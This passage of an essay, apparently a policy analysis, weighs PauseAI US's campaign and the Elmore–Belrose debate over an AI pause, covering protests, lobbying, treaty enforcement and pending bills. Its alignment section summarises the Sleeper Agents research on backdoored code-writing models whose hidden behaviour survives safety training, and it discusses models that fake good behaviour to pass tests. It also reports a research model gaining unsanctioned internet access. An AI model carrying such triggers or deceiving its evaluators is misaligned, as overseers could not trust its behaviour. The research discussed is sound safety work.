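Critics also found Elmore's demands vague. She answered that legislators write the details of a law whatever campaigners propose, so a campaign's job is to show what the public wants the law to achieve. Miles thought any given policy had at least a 20% chance of making things worse, so shouting for one felt "almost dishonest" to him. By the end he agreed that pausing was better than not pausing, but he was still unsure that *campaigning* for a pause would improve matters, because political actions so often backfire.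 Elmore told him that one of her co-organisers was surer about the campaign than about the policy. Miles still did not want to campaign himself, but the conversation made him want somebody to do it.

Elmore took the danger of partisanship most seriously. Her nightmare was that Donald Trump would say he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents would turn against the idea overnight. She had no real solution beyond building a varied coalition, and thought politicians would fight over AI whether or not safety campaigners took part. So far the public has not divided by party. Trump came out against slowing down, yet Ortutay and Sanders found concern about AI's speed in both parties, and few Americans thought either party handled the issue better. This could change as more candidates campaign on AI. Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate change had become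 polarised in America and that his group must avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

### From the Meta protest to Congress

After the Meta protest, Elmore organised a second one in a San Francisco park on 21 October 2023, one of seven around the world before the British government's AI safety summit. It drew less press than the Meta protest. She suspected this was because reporters could easily follow a conflict between activists and a company, while a gathering about a summit in another country had no clear opponent. She chose OpenAI for the next protest partly for that reason.

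She then founded PauseAI US, which is legally separate from the international PauseAI organisation, largely because it lobbies and has to follow American lobbying law. In late 2024, Elmore told forum readers in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that the group had no big funders and that the foundation Open Philanthropy would not support it "for political reasons". PauseAI US later raised $100,000 from one appeal, which it described as more than a third of its 2025 runway, implying a budget below $300,000 for the year. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, announced a $200,000 grant in *PauseAI US* (2026). By comparison, the pro-industry political network Leading the Future has reported raising more than $75 million.

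Elmore had expected to spend most of her time protesting against companies. She told the podcaster Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that the group instead increasingly helps voters talk to their representatives. In 2026 she moved from San Francisco to Washington to be closer to that work.

One example was PauseCon, a gathering of volunteers in Washington that year. A MIRI employee who attended in a personal capacity gives a favourable account in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. PauseAI US trained the volunteers and arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty of them. The volunteers asked for a global treaty to halt frontier AI and for public statements about extinction risk. Their more moderate request was support for a bipartisan bill on testing AI models. The staff asked good questions, but the writer found it hard to tell how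 well the meetings had gone, because being polite is part of the staff's job. A protest at the Capitol drew little attention from people who weren't taking part.

PauseAI US had about 30 local groups at the time and hoped to reach 75 by the end of the year. Its fundraising page now lists over 50 groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. These figures measure effort, and the closest the group comes to citing a result is its claim that 500 calls went towards "successfully preventing AI regulation preemption", meaning a federal law that would override the states' own AI rules. That is less than one call for each of the 535 members of Congress, so it is hard to tell how much credit the group deserves. Senator Bernie Sanders is the best-known politician to take up the issue, and Elmore attributes his interest to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,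 a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. PauseAI US expects most of its impact to come from making milder measures seem acceptable, which is plausible but very hard to measure.

Its critics are right that the protests have stayed small. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, where Elmore spoke. A London march of about 300 people in February was the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Elmore has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

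PauseAI US tells its volunteers to remain nonviolent and follow the law strictly. It also rules out disruption, which probably means it gets less attention. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the Anthropic protest, had earlier gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he found a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore.

The rule became more important on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages over the previous couple of years on PauseAI's Discord server, a chat forum open to anyone. Transformer reported that PauseAI "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Posting in an open forum is weak evidence of a group's influence on someone. But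 a movement that tells the public a few companies may kill everyone has to expect that some listeners will conclude violence is justified, and its leaders can't control who those listeners are. Transformer's article suggests that organised politics gives such people something better to do with their anger.

### The break with safety researchers at AI companies

In 2023 Elmore presented the outside game as a complement to an already strong inside game, but she warned that people who depend on AI companies for pay or access to models might adopt the companies' views. That warning has since become one of her main themes.

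Elmore's reasoning goes back to her work on wild animals, when she considered whether sympathetic people should take jobs in US government agencies and wait for a chance to help. After interviews and a look at historical cases, she decided that they would usually absorb the agency's values before the chance came. In forum comments, she applies this to AI companies and guesses that, "generously", one in ten safety researchers who join will keep their original purpose. She argues that non-disclosure agreements stop these researchers from telling outsiders what they learn, and that their friends become reluctant to criticise the companies they work for. She concedes that access and the ability to blow the whistle would be useful, but doubts that they outweigh these drawbacks.

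By 2026 she was criticising people by name, calling Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had joined Anthropic, a sellout. She told Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She now puts the chance of disaster at 50 to 60%, higher than before, and believes no technical solution can work without governments in control. When the White House restricted Anthropic's Fable model that year, she welcomed it as proof that a government could stop a company. Shapira, himself a member of PauseAI US, thought Fable was useful and nowhere near the level that would threaten civilisation. She answered that people who keep going a little closer to the edge will never learn to turn around.

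The inside game has achieved more than Elmore acknowledges. Transformer credits it with securing large amounts of computing power for alignment research inside AI companies, and with helping to shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. But Trump cancelled the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. These reversals support Elmore's view that insiders need public backing to keep what they win.

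A commenter under *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* objected that resignations can slow AI only a little, because people who see no danger will carry on after worried researchers leave the companies. The commenter argued that only an international agreement could stop AI, and that somebody has to work on alignment until one exists. Elmore thinks such work has little chance of succeeding in time. She puts the chance as low as 5% that the insights needed to make superintelligence safe without slowing development are already available.

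Shapira also objected to Elmore's methods. Elmore had claimed that Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OpenAI, would have preferred Anthropic, and Shapira pointed out that she couldn't know this. She said she was willing to speculate, and that the AI industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt. Her approach here differs from the strategy in her essay. Direct Action Everywhere pressures meat companies, which strengthens the reformers who negotiate with them, whereas Elmore now directs much of her criticism at the reformers.

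## The points that divide them and the evidence on each

Very little direct exchange between Belrose and Elmore survives. After Belrose's essay appeared on 16 September 2023, and before her own appeared on the 20th, Elmore commented that Belrose "could have stopped" at the burden of proof. She then explained that she meant only that her own unpublished essay depended on the same point. Belrose answered many other readers but not this comment. Belrose's forum comments up to May 2024 show no change in her view on a pause. The later evidence therefore tests what she argued then, and she might argue something different now.

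### Who has to prove their case

Belrose compares AI with other new technologies, and so wants campaigners to show that the benefits of a pause would significantly outweigh the drawbacks. One reader pointed out that the burden of proof depends on the comparison. It falls on campaigners if building AI is like writing a computer program, which people don't usually need permission to do, but on developers if it is like bringing a more intelligent form of life to live among us, which people don't usually do. In The Inside View, Elmore attributes the view that campaigners bear the burden to a belief, common in the technology industry, that people have a right to build whatever they want unless someone has a huge reason to stop them. She wants governments to stop development first and then work out whether it is safe.

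The history of safety regulation gives some support to both Belrose and Elmore. A commenter under Elmore's essay noted that governments restricted DDT, asbestos and leaded petrol only after people had used them for years, and that American drug companies did not have to prove their products safe until 1938. The commenter also distrusted public opinion as a judge of safety. In almost all of the 20 countries covered by one survey, more people thought genetically modified food unsafe than safe, despite strong scientific agreement that it is safe. Another commenter replied that builders and toymakers now have to meet safety standards, and that it would be odd to excuse the companies best placed to test a system from testing it. The first commenter answered that those standards came from decades of experience with the products.

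Drug regulation also shows how Belrose and Elmore differ. A chemist may make a new compound without first proving it safe, because regulators can step in before it reaches patients. Belrose prefers similar rules for AI, which would take effect when a model shows dangerous abilities in tests. Elmore objects that this approach "requires building stuff that you don't know is safe first". Her objection is much stronger if a model could do serious harm before its developer finishes testing it.

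A simple calculation shows when the burden of proof matters. Let *B* be the harm a pause would be expected to prevent and *C* the harm it would be expected to cause. Someone with no presumption either way would pause whenever *B* is greater than *C*. The two sides each add a safety margin, *k*:

Belrose: pause only if *B* > *k* × *C*

Elmore: pause unless *C* > *k* × *B*

If *k* is 3, the two rules give opposite answers when neither harm is more than three times the other, and agree otherwise. Belrose's estimates are far outside that range. She thought tyranny under a working global pause was at least 15 times as likely as catastrophe from failed alignment, so she would reject such a pause even under Elmore's rule. Manheim was therefore probably right to say, in a comment on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, that the difficulty of alignment was a much larger crux. The burden of proof matters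 most to people who are unsure about the risks.

No experiment can settle who should carry it. Legislators can, by deciding what happens when the evidence is unclear.

### Whether training reliably produces aligned models

One reader told Belrose that RLHF only teaches a model to play a nicer character, not to adopt the goal behind the good behaviour. Belrose replied that adopting a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations, which researchers can measure, at least in principle. The reader was thinking of a model that behaves well only as a means to some other end, and such a model might pass every test until good behaviour stopped serving that end.

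Hubinger and colleagues tested a related problem in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One training method, which searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the model against them, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the fault better. The result is consistent with the earlier example of a toy network with a trigger.

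But the researchers had planted the behaviour. They showed that safety training can fail to remove a hidden fault, but not that ordinary training creates one. Belrose had also suggested a remedy in 2023, which was to train a new network on text generated by the corrected model. If the trigger never appears in that text, the new network isn't trained to respond to it as the old one did. She admitted that this would take a lot of computing power. It would also be little help if the fault came from ordinary training, since the new network might develop it too.

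A commenter on Belrose's essay proposed a similar experiment in 2023. Researchers would teach a model to betray others in a game, then count the rounds of training on new data needed to remove the habit. The commenter expected gradient descent to destroy any internal process that did not help the model give correct answers. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that gradient descent doesn't do this reliably.

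In 2023 Belrose was already "pretty pessimistic" about tracing networks circuit by circuit, and she expected less demanding methods to be more useful. The difficulty of understanding networks from the inside therefore weakens her position less than it may seem to.

Her essay also gives an example of a stronger model helping alignment research. Researchers had just trained efficient language models to follow instructions using only text written by a larger model that had already been through RLHF. This let them keep unsafe material out of the training data. One reader doubted that this would help with a model as clever as a person, because such a model could work out objectionable ideas it had never seen.

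Commenters also disagreed about how much research depends on new models. One considered a year of current progress more valuable than ten years of work from before 2018, because researchers now had good models to study. Another replied that some useful alignment research still did not involve language models and could have been done in 2017. This commenter also warned that future AI might differ from today's language models in ways that matter for alignment. If so, experiments on current models would be a less reliable guide than Belrose hopes.

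In The Inside View, Elmore suggests that researchers could use a pause to look for safer designs and return to theory, with the money and attention of a Manhattan Project. She thinks the small field that existed before 2017 is a poor guide to what such an effort could achieve. Nobody has tried this, so her proposal and Belrose's prediction that research would get worse in a pause are both untested.

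To settle the question, researchers would need to know whether alignment methods that work on one generation of models keep working on the next, including when a model can tell that it is being tested. In a comment on Belrose's essay, Tom McGrath suggested checking whether clumsy, detectable deception appears before skilled deception. If it does, researchers will have time to learn from it. Joe Collman replied that showing deception can happen is much easier than ruling out every form of it. Belrose's case would be much stronger if outside evaluators judged that a model was clearly capable of causing a catastrophe but safe *because of its training*.

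### Whether states would join a pause and keep to it

Belrose doubts that all the necessary countries would sign. She argues in her essay that even the ban on chemical weapons is a poor precedent, because AI would give a country a far greater military advantage. She expects something more like the race to build the atomic bomb. Manheim cited the nuclear treaties that came later, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American–Soviet arms agreements. His critic replied that the great powers accepted limits only after building enormous arsenals. The treaties are good evidence that rivals can inspect each other, but weaker evidence that they would agree not to build a powerful technology that neither yet had.

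Campaigners for a pause say critics misrepresent what they want. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a joint pause by the United States and China, and an opponent keeps attacking a pause by America alone. It quotes PauseAI's demand for a treaty that China would also have to sign. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests for a pause, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China and then the rest of the world. These proposals answer critics who think campaigners want America to stop alone, but they don't answer Belrose, who objects that America might end up alone whatever campaigners intend. Elmore may also be more willing than other campaigners to let America go first. The Inside View titles one part of her interview "China Won't Be Racing Just Yet So The US Should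 Pause".

Whether a government would keep to an agreement depends on what it expects to gain by cheating. Suppose that secret training would bring it an advantage *G* but expose it to a danger *D* from its own AI. Inspectors would catch it with probability *q*, and being caught would cost it *L*. It has reason to comply if:

*G* − *D* < *q* × *L*

Belrose argues that *G* is enormous. Campaigners try to convince governments that *D* is enormous too. The supporter in the dialogue also thinks *q* could be high, because each side could monitor the other's data centres with methods less intrusive than some past nuclear inspections.

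He adds that China has a stronger incentive to stop because it is behind, and that Xi Jinping has expressed some concern about AI risk. Chinese developers' best models trail the leading American ones by only some months, close enough for their absence from a pause to matter. One of these developers, Moonshot, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot gave up some capability for safety, but it was still advancing quickly, as its previous model had scored 33%.

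An American pause might slow Chinese companies too, since some of them train their models on the outputs of American ones. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted an unnamed US official as saying that the US government saw this as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. If the official is right, a partial pause would soon leave Chinese companies without stronger models to copy, and America would lose less of its lead than Belrose feared.

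Company leaders voiced support for a slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI stopped some of its work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

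These halts show that a leading company can stop and restart without obvious disaster. They offer little evidence about a treaty, which would have to hold when a government badly wanted to resume and suspected that its rivals already had. OpenAI chose when to stop, what to stop and when it was satisfied with its own repairs. It did not have to trust a rival or admit a foreign inspector, and it lost days rather than years. The halt did not test overhang either, because at the rate of chip improvement Belrose assumes, eleven days would add less than 1% to the computing a dollar buys.

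A smaller agreement would be a better test of Belrose's forecast. The United States and China could start by monitoring a few of each other's data centres and agree in advance what would trigger a pause, much as the supporter in Astral Codex Ten suggests. Her forecast would look less likely if inspectors then caught a violation staged to test them, and much more likely if the two governments couldn't agree even to this smaller step.

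### Whether a simple demand produces good policy

Elmore would leave the details of a pause to legislators, whereas Belrose judges a pause by the version they would probably adopt. Belrose predicted that when and how to lift it would become a culture-war issue, "almost totally divorced from the actual state of safety research". Elmore similarly feared that the slogan itself would become a culture-war issue.

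Leicht develops Belrose's side of the argument in *Press Play To Continue*, written in 2026 about proposals to ban the construction of data centres. He thinks such a ban would crash the AI market and stop the progress it pays for. He expects campaigns for a pause to fail and leave the politics of AI worse. A ban on data centres is a simple demand, but it could restrict the AI people already use while a company with enough existing chips carried on training frontier models. It is also easier to win support for than a treaty, because local voters have already turned against data centres for their own reasons.

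*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law yet. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
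| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of these would impose the indefinite halt that Elmore wants. The MONITOR Act comes close to her view of the burden of proof, but applies it to release rather than development. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause because it limits growth, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It also has much in common with the capability tests and liability rules that Belrose supported in 2023. As Elmore predicted, legislators have responded to public worry with proposals more careful than the slogan. But passing a good bill is harder than writing one, and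 it is unclear how much campaigners for a pause influenced these proposals.

Before the November midterms, Hashim wrote in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats had signalled strong opposition to an earlier bill, GAAIA, because they did not want to give Republicans a win. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. The parties were competing for credit. This differed somewhat from the partisan conflict Elmore had imagined, because voters had not split into a party for AI safety and a party against it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, which is a weak basis for a bipartisan law.

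Another problem with Elmore's division of labour is that leaving the details to legislators also leaves them to the industry's well-funded lobbyists. Leading the Future has raised hundreds of times the annual budget of PauseAI US. Money did not decide the local ballot measures on data centres, but it may matter more in Congress, where lobbyists can work on definitions and exemptions that few voters will read.

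A law could also go too far. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in November 2026 that over-regulation and a permanent halt are the smaller risks. There is good reason to agree if the alternative might be extinction, because a later government can repeal a bad law, though Barnett's example of Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that governments don't always do so. A permanent halt would also be a great loss if alignment turned out to be as easy as Belrose thinks. But Congress has not yet passed any of the three bills, and it would have to do much more before over-regulation became the more likely mistake.

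Elmore will have been right to leave the details to others if public pressure leads to a law that creates working evaluations and a regulator able to stop a dangerous training run. If the law is instead a hasty ban that companies can avoid by moving abroad, that would support Belrose's decision to judge the slogan by what governments do with it.
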